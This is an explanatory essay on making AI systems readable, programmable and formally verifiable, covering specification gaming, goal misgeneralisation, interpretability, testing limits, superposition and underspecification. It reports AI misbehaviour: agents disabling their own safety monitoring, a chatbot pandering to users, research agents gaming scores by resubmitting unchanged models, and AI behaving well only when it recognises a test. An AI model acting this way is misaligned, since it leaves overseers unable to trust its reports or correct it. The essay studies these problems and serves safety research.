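# Building AI systems that can be read, programmed and proved to follow their specifications

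## What it means for a system to do what its designers mean

Engineers write ordinary software line by line, and someone who knows the programming language can usually work out why it behaves as it does. To build a machine-learning system, they instead choose a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers until the outputs score well on examples. Nobody writes down the rules that result. Researchers in one branch of AI safety want to build learning systems whose inner workings people can read, change on purpose and check by proof, so that a written specification fixes what the system does. A specification is a statement, formal or in plain language, of what a system must and must not do. Making sure that it also captures what the designers meant is a separate problem.

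Programmers faced this problem long before machine learning dominated the field. Warren Teitelman, of the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, added a feature named DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", to the firm's version of the language Lisp. His *History of Interlisp* dates it to 1970; Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983) gives 1968. The idea came to him one night at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters. He reasoned that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have known what he was trying to type without knowing what the program was for. So he made Lisp respond to an unknown name by running a routine that compared it with known names suited to the context, instead of stopping with an error. If the nearest name differed only by a doubled or transposed letter, the routine substituted it, printed a notice and carried on. The user had to approve looser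 matches. People would start a computation, go for coffee and come back to find it finished, with several corrections made.

An early manual chapter, *Automatic Error Correction*, limits DWIM to errors that another Lisp programmer could correct without knowing the program's purpose. This covers meaning only in the narrow sense of what the user meant to type. An accident at the laboratory Xerox PARC shows what that leaves out. According to *DWIM*, an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, Teitelman had added the feature to the command interpreter there. A colleague typed `delete *$` to clear out old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were no such files, so DWIM printed a notice that it was assuming `delete *` and began to delete every file on the disk. The colleague stopped it after about half a dozen. DWIM could not have determined from the characters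 he typed that he wanted nothing deleted if there were no backup files.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, which nobody had meant (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes DWIM ("Do What I Mean") as a small version of the "alignment" problem, in which people give machines ambiguous or mistaken instructions but still want the machines to do what they meant.

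### From intention to effects

Suppose a company runs a robot that fetches boxes from warehouse aisles where people also work. The company wants nobody to get hurt, so it writes a specification with one rule, that the robot must never enter an aisle while a person is in it. A training signal stands in for this specification, the robot's neural network learns a function from that signal, and the robot's movements then have effects in the world. Each step, from writing the rule to moving the robot, can fail to preserve what the company meant.

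The designers' meaning can be lost as soon as someone writes the rule. If the rule covers only a robot entering an aisle, a robot already working there can carry on at full speed when a worker walks in, though the company surely meant to protect her too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a simple example from programming: "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A typical language model writes code for the first reading, and the code runs without errors whichever one the user meant. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap. The term is most useful for the part of the gap that arises before any program exists, between what a specification says and what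 its writers meant, because checking the program against the specification cannot reveal it.

The next step, turning the specification into a training signal, requires a few terms. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes between a particular input and the output. The loss is a number that measures how bad the outputs are. Backpropagation works out, for every weight at once, which direction of change would lower the loss. Training moves each weight a small step in that direction and repeats this many times. Some training instead uses a reward, which is a number to raise. In either case, somebody has to turn a sentence about aisles and people into a number before the procedure can use it.

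Training rewards only what the number measures. Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba learned to drive backward. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, 2026) gives an example with more serious consequences, in which training a chatbot to say things that users approve of teaches it to pander to their opinions. Researchers call this specification gaming. In the warehouse, the company might subtract points whenever a badge reader registers a worker in the aisle that the robot is entering. The robot would then lose no points for entering an aisle occupied only by a visitor without a badge.

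Training can also produce the wrong function even when the score is right on every example. Training fixes a network's behaviour only on those examples, and many different functions agree on them. How the network behaves on all other inputs is called generalisation. Mitchell tells of a researcher who grew suspicious of an image classifier's good results. The labels were correct, but the images of different classes were stored in databases with slightly different access times, and the program was sorting the images by how long each file took to open. Similarly, if every worker in the warehouse robot's training footage wears an orange vest, a network that detects orange vests gets a perfect score, and the robot drives into the aisle where a visitor stands in a grey coat.

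Finally, suppose the network classifies every image correctly. A loaded robot still needs some distance to stop, and a person can step into the aisle after the camera captures a frame but before the wheels cross the line. Because the rule is about people and aisles and the network only turns images into motor commands, a guarantee about the rule requires a formal specification, a proof, and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings.

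Engineers have long divided the checking of a system into validation and verification. Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety defines validation as asking "did I build the right system?" and verification as asking "did I build the system right?" Verification in this broad sense includes any evidence, such as test results, that a system meets its specification. Formal verification is the strictest kind, a mathematical proof that the system meets a formal specification for every allowed input. A thousand trial runs of the robot cover a thousand situations, while a proof covers every situation its assumptions allow. When proofs of program correctness were in vogue, programmers joked about a feature named DWIMC, "Do What I Mean, Correctly". A proof can supply the "Correctly", but it takes the specification as given. As Lahiri points out, only the user can say whether a specification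 is correct, because the user's intention exists only in the user's head.

### Two senses of "white-box"

The learned function is harder to inspect than anything else between the designers' intention and the system's behavior in the warehouse, although in one sense it is completely open. Some writers call neural networks white boxes and others call them black boxes, and much of their disagreement comes from using the terms differently.

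The interpretability researcher Nora Belrose set out the first sense in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argued that networks are white boxes because people have full read-write access to their internals. A brain, by contrast, has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of them, and parents have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments to shape their children. Someone who has a network's weights can compute how to change each one to improve performance on any criterion that can be expressed as a number, without understanding what the weights do. Belrose also argued that this method is almost impossible to trick, because the calculation includes everything the network computes, even a secret plan.

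Her critics agree that we have this access but deny that it gives us much insight. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes imagines a language model that reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt. He says it might take him decades to find a satisfying answer to why it did not output "banana". By contrast, if an aircraft tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can explain it fairly soon, and Linux developers can often explain the operating system's odd behaviour in minutes. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a shorter reply, similarly argues that having the weights is a reason for hope, but that the slow pace of interpretability research undermines it.

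A bare set of weights lacks the labels that the critics want. An earlier essay, *Learning human preferences*, distinguishes white-box knowledge of a system, meaning knowledge of its algorithm, from "structured" white-box knowledge, which also includes what each part does or means. The connections between parts do not determine their labels. For example, in a diagram of an agent with modules marked "beliefs" and "preferences", one can swap the two names without changing any connection. Labelling is even harder in neural networks because of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap.

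Byrnes grew tired of the argument and asked everybody to stop using both terms. He had a point, since each side was describing the same object accurately. White-box access here means being able to see and change a model's weights and activations, whether or not anyone understands them, which keeps what is true in Belrose's usage. A readable model also has parts that a person can understand and use to predict what it will do. Access is very useful, but Belrose's case for it depends on having the right criterion to optimise. The owner of the backward Roomba could have seen every weight and been no better off, because the problem was in the score. Byrnes's figure of decades dates from 2023. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of the field that Anthropic has since extended methods for tracing the pathways behind specific outputs to production-scale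 models.

A faithful explanation of a model describes the computation the model performs, rather than another computation that gives the same answers. Matching the model's behaviour is not enough, because different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour. For example, one can always add an idle part to a description of a machine without changing what the machine does. An explanation can also match all the behaviour seen so far and still be wrong, as "the robot stops because it detects a person" fits every entry in the warehouse log before the day of the grey coat.

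### Readable, programmable, provable

The programme makes three demands on a system. It should be readable, so that an engineer can find the part of the robot's network that represents "a person is present" and can tell from it when the robot will stop. It should be programmable, so that she can change one piece of behaviour, such as by making a forklift driver count as a person, without changing the rest. It should also be provable, so that someone can formally verify that it meets its specification. Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee meeting the others.

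Basu and colleagues tested whether reading information in a model's activations makes it possible to correct the model's answers. They used 400 short patient cases with labels from physicians, 144 of which contained a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose language model, flagged 65 of the 144. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, had a 98.2% chance of ranking a random hazardous case above a random harmless one (a measure called AUROC). The activations therefore contained information that did not reach the answers. The team then tried to correct the answers by steering, which means altering the activations while the model runs. The most successful attempt corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of the 65 correct detections. They also tried Steerling-8B, a model whose architecture routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts. Overriding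 the concepts most relevant to each hazard corrected 17 of 85 misses and lost 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than overriding concepts at random.

Basu and colleagues take this to suggest fundamental limits to steering, and that seems to me too strong a reading of two small models.

The probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it when it answers, so the probe may not have given a faithful explanation. A third method corrected no errors, but it relied on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features, and the team had trained it on the text of the same 400 cases, which is very little data for the purpose. The results still support the narrower finding that one can read a hazard from a model's activations with near-perfect accuracy and fail to correct most of the errors. In *Interpretability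 Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the whole field should face tests of this kind, and that it needs new methods less than it needs a habit of judging insights by the concrete decisions and interventions they make possible.

Engineers can also control a network, or prove something about it, without being able to read it. The warehouse company can retrain its network on footage of people in grey coats, and the robot may well start stopping for them, but this wouldn't show anyone which weights now do what, or assure them that nothing else changed. Software can calculate bounds on a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once, so an engineer could prove that the speed command never exceeds walking pace without knowing what any weight stands for. That proof would cover only one fixed set of weights, so if the company retrained the robot on the grey coats,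 it would have no proof about speed until someone ran the verification again. People can also understand a system without having proved it correct, as with Linux, whose developers can explain most of what it does and still find bugs in it.

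## The case for systems that can be read, programmed and proved correct

Making a system readable and proving things about it takes more work than training a network and testing it. People who think the extra work worthwhile have different reasons, and some of them would drop a step, but the fullest version of their case has five premises:

1. Some AI systems will work where one failure could be disastrous, so people need good grounds for believing that failures will be extremely rare.
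2. Testing alone cannot supply those grounds.
3. A specification constrains a system only if its terms correspond to something the system computes.
4. Engineers can build capable systems in which they can check that correspondence.
5. No easier method gives as much assurance.

Hardly anyone disputes that some settings require very low failure rates. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to pass rigorous certification, and argues that AI systems with comparable stakes should meet standards at least as strict. Low-stakes programs, such as those that recommend films, don't need proofs. The other four premises are all disputed.

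### What testing can establish

Suppose the warehouse company tests the robot *n* times by sending it towards a person in an aisle, and it stops every time. If the trials are independent and the robot has probability *p* of failing each one, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5%, because any larger *p* would make *n* successes in a row less likely than that. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

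A thousand clean trials therefore give a bound of 0.3%. If the robot comes to an occupied aisle 200 times a day, the company still can't rule out a failure every other day. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and a single failure along the way raises the number to about 4.7 million. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, which suggests that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That "probably" is rather weak, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one.

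The bound also holds only while conditions match those in the trials. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. Warehouse workers who learn that the robot always stops may likewise start stepping out closer to it. An attacker is a worse problem, because he can search for the one input in ten million that makes the system fail. Users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

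A model with a high average score can still be unreliable, even when nobody is attacking it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get every variant in a family right on every repeated run. These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy things in general, because the team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Still, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a warehouse robot depends on, and extra reasoning helped far less there than it did on text.

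In *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli, who led DeepMind's work on safe and robust AI, gave another reason to distrust a handful of test questions. A few questions in a job interview reveal a lot about a person because the interviewer is human too and knows roughly how people think. But a network may label images very accurately and then, after a slight change to the pixels, label a school bus an ostrich. Kohli's team built automated adversaries to search for the worst such inputs, and also wanted mathematical proofs that a network's outputs would always stay within given bounds. He regarded this as part of making AI work at all, just as keeping a bridge standing is part of designing it.

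Testers can establish a lower failure rate than the 3/*n* rule gives if they know something about how the system works. Say the robot has a camera and a laser scanner, and each misses a person at most once in a thousand times. If their failures are independent, both will miss her at most once in a million times, and the company can establish this with only about 6,000 trials. But a pallet that hides her from the camera may hide her from the scanner too, and testing each sensor separately won't reveal this, so engineers have to understand the causes of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Deep learning doesn't yet have a theory that good. So testing is enough for modest failure rates in stable conditions, but not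 for very rare failures or determined attackers.

### Tying the words of a specification to the machine

A computer can check the rule "never enter an aisle while a person is in it" only if each term corresponds to some quantity. "Enter" is easy to define this way because the robot's position is already a number, but "person" is much harder.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar rule for a chatbot, that it must never give harmful advice. Defining harm by its effects would require a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can verify that version until "believes" corresponds to something in the network's activations that can be reliably extracted.

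Engineers could avoid specifying a difficult word such as "person" by letting a trained classifier define it, but the word would then mean whatever the classifier detects as a person. An engineer could validly prove that a robot never enters an aisle while its classifier detects a person, and the robot could still hit a visitor in a grey coat whom the classifier missed.

Even so, the third premise is too strong. An engineer can prove the walking-pace limit without reading the network. The company could also fit a light curtain across each aisle that cuts power to the wheels, and prove properties of only the curtain and the brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues, who want a quantitative guarantee about a system's effects, say that such a guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI. They add that engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole vehicle when they can't specify correctness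 for its object detector.

A narrower premise still holds, which is that every term in a specification has to correspond to something people can measure. When a term refers to what the network itself has detected or concluded, somebody has to be able to read the network. Guarantees from outside the network still require some understanding, too. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to understand the world model, since the guarantee is only as good as that model.

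### Why people want to read the system itself

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, began working on readable models while helping the power company Con Edison predict manhole failures in New York's electricity grid. She later turned to decisions about people, such as who gets bail. In 2019 she argued that courts and hospitals should use models that are readable by design instead of explaining black-box models after the fact. She reasoned that any explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong in some cases, because one that always agreed with it would amount to the black box itself. She also denied that readability usually reduces accuracy, since on many datasets a large number of models do about equally well, and a simple one is likely to be among them. One of her examples was a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences, which predicted re-arrest about as accurately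 as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, assumed that powerful systems would be neural networks and wanted developers to be able to understand them. In 2020 he proposed that developers should find out, before deploying a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. A definition of danger based on behaviour can be applied only once the system is running, which may be too late, so Filan wanted definitions based on the system's structure. He also wanted the method for reading networks to be simple and trustworthy, since using one unverified network to explain another would leave developers with a second network to verify.

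Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, welcomed the work but thought it unlikely to prevent catastrophe. He guessed that an image classifier cost about $50 to train, while researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years, or $2.5 million, on understanding one, 50,000 times as much. Filan replied that later efforts would learn from the early ones, and that the cost of understanding a network need not grow faster than its size if its parts were modular. Shah's estimate also assumed that people would do the interpreting. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, thinks interpretability is especially suitable for automation because experiments on a network give quick feedback.

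Carlsmith distinguishes three routes to more transparent AI. One, which he calls open agency, is to build a readable system from opaque parts. A company is a bit like this, since outsiders can read its memos but not its employees' brains. The memos are useful only if they give the real reasons for what the company does, and AI systems' written chains of reasoning often don't give the real reasons for what the systems do. Another route is interpretability, which means making the networks themselves less opaque, but he worries that a superhuman system may think in concepts that people cannot grasp. The third is to replace machine learning with a new paradigm in which engineers understand the system because they wrote it. He calls this by far the most speculative of the three, since nothing else is nearly as powerful as machine learning. He also suggests that the switch could wait until people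 are about to build superintelligence, and that automated researchers might find the new paradigm.

In *Goal*, Johannes Mayer wants people to start now on writing the algorithms of intelligence directly. These algorithms would stay fixed, and only the system's world model would change as it learns. One critic answered that machine learning already works this way. People write the training procedure and the network's arithmetic in readable code, and only the learned contents are unreadable, as they would be in Mayer's system too. Mayer replied that designers who understood the program could restrict which world models it forms or limit how many steps ahead it searches for plans. He admits he doesn't know which restriction would keep dangerous contents out of the world model. The critic added that nobody knows how deep a search has to go before it finds dangerous plans, which may well be shorter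 than the plans people want. Judging by this exchange, Mayer's proposal is still a research question rather than a method.

### What a label guarantees

John Wentworth, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, disputes the assumption behind all such plans that a model written in logic or probability is inherently readable. He takes a clear-looking textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. As with the agent's "beliefs" and "preferences" modules, replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings would not change any result. The same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. Wentworth argues that interpretability consists of connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, and that checking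 that a node named "tree" represents trees is no easier than checking that a neuron does. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

This mistake could easily happen in the warehouse. A programmer writes the rule "if person_present then stop" and sets person_present from the badge reader. Anyone can read the rule, but it doesn't treat a visitor without a badge as a person.

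One reader of Wentworth's essay agreed with its point but thought the title too strong. The reader argued that a method that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than a network that needs 5,000, but that nobody will understand either if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. Mayer's answer concerns structure. Researchers have found a network that does modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, and that method is harder to follow than the obvious one even when written as well-labelled Python code. The reader replied that the obvious program has no unlabelled parameters, whereas a program for a real task would have many, and suggested comparing an image classifier of 100 million weights with one of five million lines of code and a million nonsense variable names.

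Wentworth is right that writing "person" in a program does nothing to make the label refer to people. Structure still helps, because the engineer can see which labels the program uses and what depends on each one. With the badge-reader rule, she has one variable to check against the world and could find the fault in an afternoon. It is much less clear whether that advantage holds in a system that has learned millions of variables.

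### The bitter lesson and the price of being readable

Those millions of variables raise an objection from the history of AI. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge. Chess programs that encoded grandmasters' knowledge lost to programs that used massive search, and much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argued that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but that progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from search and learning.

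Mayer's critic turned this into a dilemma. A system that is useful in the world needs a vast number of facts, such as that tyres are usually black. Typing them in by hand would be a hopelessly large job. If a learning algorithm finds them instead, they end up as unlabelled entries in an enormous table, and the designers again have a system they cannot read.

Filan accepted the lesson, but suggested that training should favour readable models, because people will probably struggle to design models by hand that are both readable and capable. The algorithm would still find the contents of the model, while the designers would constrain its form. Sutton's history counts heavily against writing intelligence out by hand, as Mayer proposes, but less against constraining what is learned, provided the constraint doesn't hinder learning much.

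Shah doubted the evidence from Rudin and others that models could be both readable and accurate, which he found came mostly from simple tasks with few inputs. In one of the harder tasks, picking out a certain class of consonants in recorded speech, a neural network reached an AUROC of about 0.95 and a small decision tree about 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. He compared the argument that many good models exist, so some must be readable, to arguing that there are many NBA players, so some must be short. By then, Rudin's group had also built a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. This shows that readable models are not limited to tables of numbers, but identifying birds is far from general competence, and researchers have only more recently begun to measure what language models lose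 by being made readable. Shah and Rudin agree that people should use a simple model where it does the job.

### The rival strategy: train, test and monitor

Most developers do none of this. They train a model, test its behaviour, monitor it in use and train it again when something goes wrong. Carlsmith makes a strong case for studying AI from the outside, which he calls "behavioral science". People trust surgeons and pilots without any access to their brains. With an AI, researchers can run huge numbers of controlled experiments at computer speed, change one detail at a time, and repeat them all after every change in training. He thinks it may not be very hard to reach the point where people would trust an AI of roughly human ability more than a human to turn down a chance to take over the world.

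The best recent evidence for this strategy comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each for about half an hour on one processor and comparing scores. The score was a geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left any one of them unimproved. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

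The team also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair, because the humans submitted one idea each time and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, with about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

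Results like these challenge the claim that no easier method gives as much assurance. For failures that people can already measure, agents are improving models in days, at about $4 an hour, and a programme that promises proofs some years from now has to compete with that. But the agents only reduce failures. In two comparison runs on sycophancy they closed about 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score, which is far from a failure rate of one in a million. They also need a benchmark to improve on, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the things their method can't yet address. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and the team notes that these agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

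Carlsmith identifies a deeper limit of testing. The behaviour that matters most is what a powerful AI would do with a real opportunity to seize control, and nobody can safely give it one to find out. Researchers have to infer the answer from safe situations, but an AI that wanted such an opportunity would have strong reason to behave well in those. If it can recognise a test, passing more tests doesn't help show what it would do with a real opportunity.

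Proofs rest on assumptions about the world as well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy does, and that a world model at least lets people examine the assumptions. Carlsmith expects behavioural experiments and transparency tools to work best together. Chen and colleagues' agents had already combined the two. They defended against disguised harmful requests by using ordinary safety training and editing the direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses, which earlier researchers had found by studying models' internals.

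## What in deep learning stands in the way

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, but the loss does not reward parts that people can name. This is the main difficulty in building a capable system and then checking what its parts stand for. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside networks, usually starts by splitting a network into parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains why the obvious parts are unsuitable. A single neuron, the unit that produces one activation, often responds to several unrelated things. Attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, often do too. Some concepts also seem to spread across several layers, the successive stages of the computation.

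### More concepts than dimensions

Superposition explains much of why neural networks are hard to read. A layer's activations are a list of *m* numbers, or a point in *m*-dimensional space, and researchers usually assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in that space. At most *m* directions can all be at right angles to one another. If the layer stores more than *m* concepts, as it does in superposition, some directions overlap, and reading off one concept also picks up a little of the others.

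In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five concepts into two numbers and reconstruct them. When the concepts were active on most inputs, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

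The pentagon's five directions each have length 1 and lie 72° from their neighbours. To read a concept, the network takes the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction, which gives the cosine of the angle between them if a single concept is active at strength 1. If only the first concept is active, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, since cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The network then subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces anything negative with zero. This leaves the first concept at 0.69 and the others at zero, so the network identifies the right concept but understates its strength.

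The network also correctly recovers two concepts at once if they are neighbours, but not otherwise. Suppose *w*₁ stands for "person", *w*₂ for "pallet" and *w*₃ for "forklift". Then *w*₁ + *w*₃ = 0.62 × *w*₂, so a person beside a forklift produces the same two numbers as a faint pallet, and no later stage of the network can tell them apart.

Whether this risk is worth taking depends on how often concepts occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two concepts that share one number, where one raises it and the other lowers it. Each concept is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. If the network used the number for only one concept and always treated the other as absent, its expected squared error would be *p*. If the concepts share the number, errors occur only when both are present and cancel out. This happens with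 probability *p*², and the network then gets both concepts wrong, so the expected error is 2*p*². Sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half, and at *p* = 0.01 it makes the error fifty times smaller. Most concepts are rare (few sentences mention forklifts, for example). A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for an enormous number of directions that overlap far less than those of the pentagon.

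If a linear probe fails to find a concept, the network may still represent it. In the same example, the best linear readout captures only half the variance of either concept, however rare the two concepts are, while a readout that zeroes negative values becomes almost perfect as they get rarer. Shi and colleagues also warn against assuming superposition too readily. A neuron can respond to two concepts whose directions are at right angles, because neither direction lines up with the neuron, and some quantities that researchers have found in language models lie along curves instead of single directions.

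Superposition is mainly an obstacle to reading a network. It also hinders programming, because pushing the activations towards "person" changes the value read off for every concept that overlaps with it. It matters much less for proofs that treat the weights as plain arithmetic, such as a proof of a bound on the robot's speed. A system can learn something complex without superposition. A program with one named variable per concept has none, and a wide enough network needn't have any either. Superposition arises because training rewards a network of limited width for representing an extra rare concept, so avoiding it requires a wider network or fewer concepts.

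### Many networks fit the same data

Even if the parts of a network were easy to read, the training data wouldn't determine which parts it had, much as the equation *x* + *y* = 10 doesn't determine *x*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source that the developers set aside for testing).

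D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault. One classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink carried information about the diagnosis, so any model trained to do well on those images would tend to use it. With underspecification, developers can get different faults by retraining a model on the same data and changing only the random seed, which sets details such as its starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues tried this with models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In every field, models that performed equally well on held-out data performed differently on stress tests, which are inputs chosen to probe one kind of behaviour.

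Some of this variation disappears in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that language models trained from different seeds diverge during training, and that only the larger ones later converge again. Convergence was less reliable for rare words than for common ones. Differences also remain in behaviour that matters for safety. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that, among models with a billion weights, two models' safety failures correlated at 0.984 when the models came from the same pretraining run, but at 0.811 when they shared only their data and safety training.

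Models that behave alike can still differ internally. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how small language models learn to resolve ambiguous words, compared copies of one model trained from different random seeds. It reports that the ability developed in much the same way in all of them, but that the attention heads responsible were in different layers. An engineer who had found the mechanism in one copy would have to look for it again in the next.

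When several functions fit the training data, the one a learner finds depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some functions sooner than others. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the optimiser, the architecture and the order of the training material among the things that shape this bias, and treats how each does so as an open question.

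Underspecification therefore blocks programming, because engineers can't reliably use a data set to control what a network does if the same data can produce noticeably different behaviour each time. They can still read one finished network or prove something about it, though they may have to start again after retraining. Every system that learns from a limited number of examples has this problem, whatever its method. A short list of learned rules could just as easily contain "orange vest" where its designers wanted "person".

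This also has an advantage, which Rudin's case for simple models relied on. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers could push training towards models with the right structure without losing accuracy on held-out data. To do that, developers must be able to say what the right structure is.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a good score, unlike the flawed one given to the backward-driving Roomba. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as learning to pursue a goal that earns high reward in the training environments but not outside them. This is more worrying than an ordinary breakdown because the agent remains competent while pursuing the wrong goal.

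The standard demonstration uses a video game called CoinRun. Researchers trained an agent to run and jump through levels full of obstacles, and rewarded it only for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still getting past the obstacles (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). "Collect the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not have favoured one over the other.

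*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a similar case in a three-dimensional world. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could succeed by following a red bot that did so. When researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite signs of negative reward.

Moving the coin in a few training levels may not be enough to fix the problem. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one level out of a thousand. An agent that always reaches the end, and never picks up a coin elsewhere, earns 99.9% of the possible reward. Training that maximises average reward has almost nothing left to improve and may stop there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training based on regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a situation and the reward the agent gets. The agent's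 regret is as large as it can be in the unusual levels, so a method that minimises the worst expected regret concentrates on them. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can still occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the worst expected regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training was more robust than the standard method, though it didn't always find a policy that minimised the worst expected regret. It also requires that training can draw on levels with the coin elsewhere, so the designers still have to allow for the coin moving.

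*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that even data that favour the right goal may not be enough for a model to learn it. The argument uses a result from Bayesian statistics that gives each candidate solution a score of roughly *nL* + λ log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the average loss and λ measures how complex the solution is. Solutions with lower scores are more probable. If a simple, wrong solution has a loss 0.001 higher than the intended one but a λ lower by 10, it remains more probable until *n* reaches about 117,000. The paper acknowledges that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the solutions that Bayesian statistics favours, so the result is a reason for concern but doesn't predict what training will produce.

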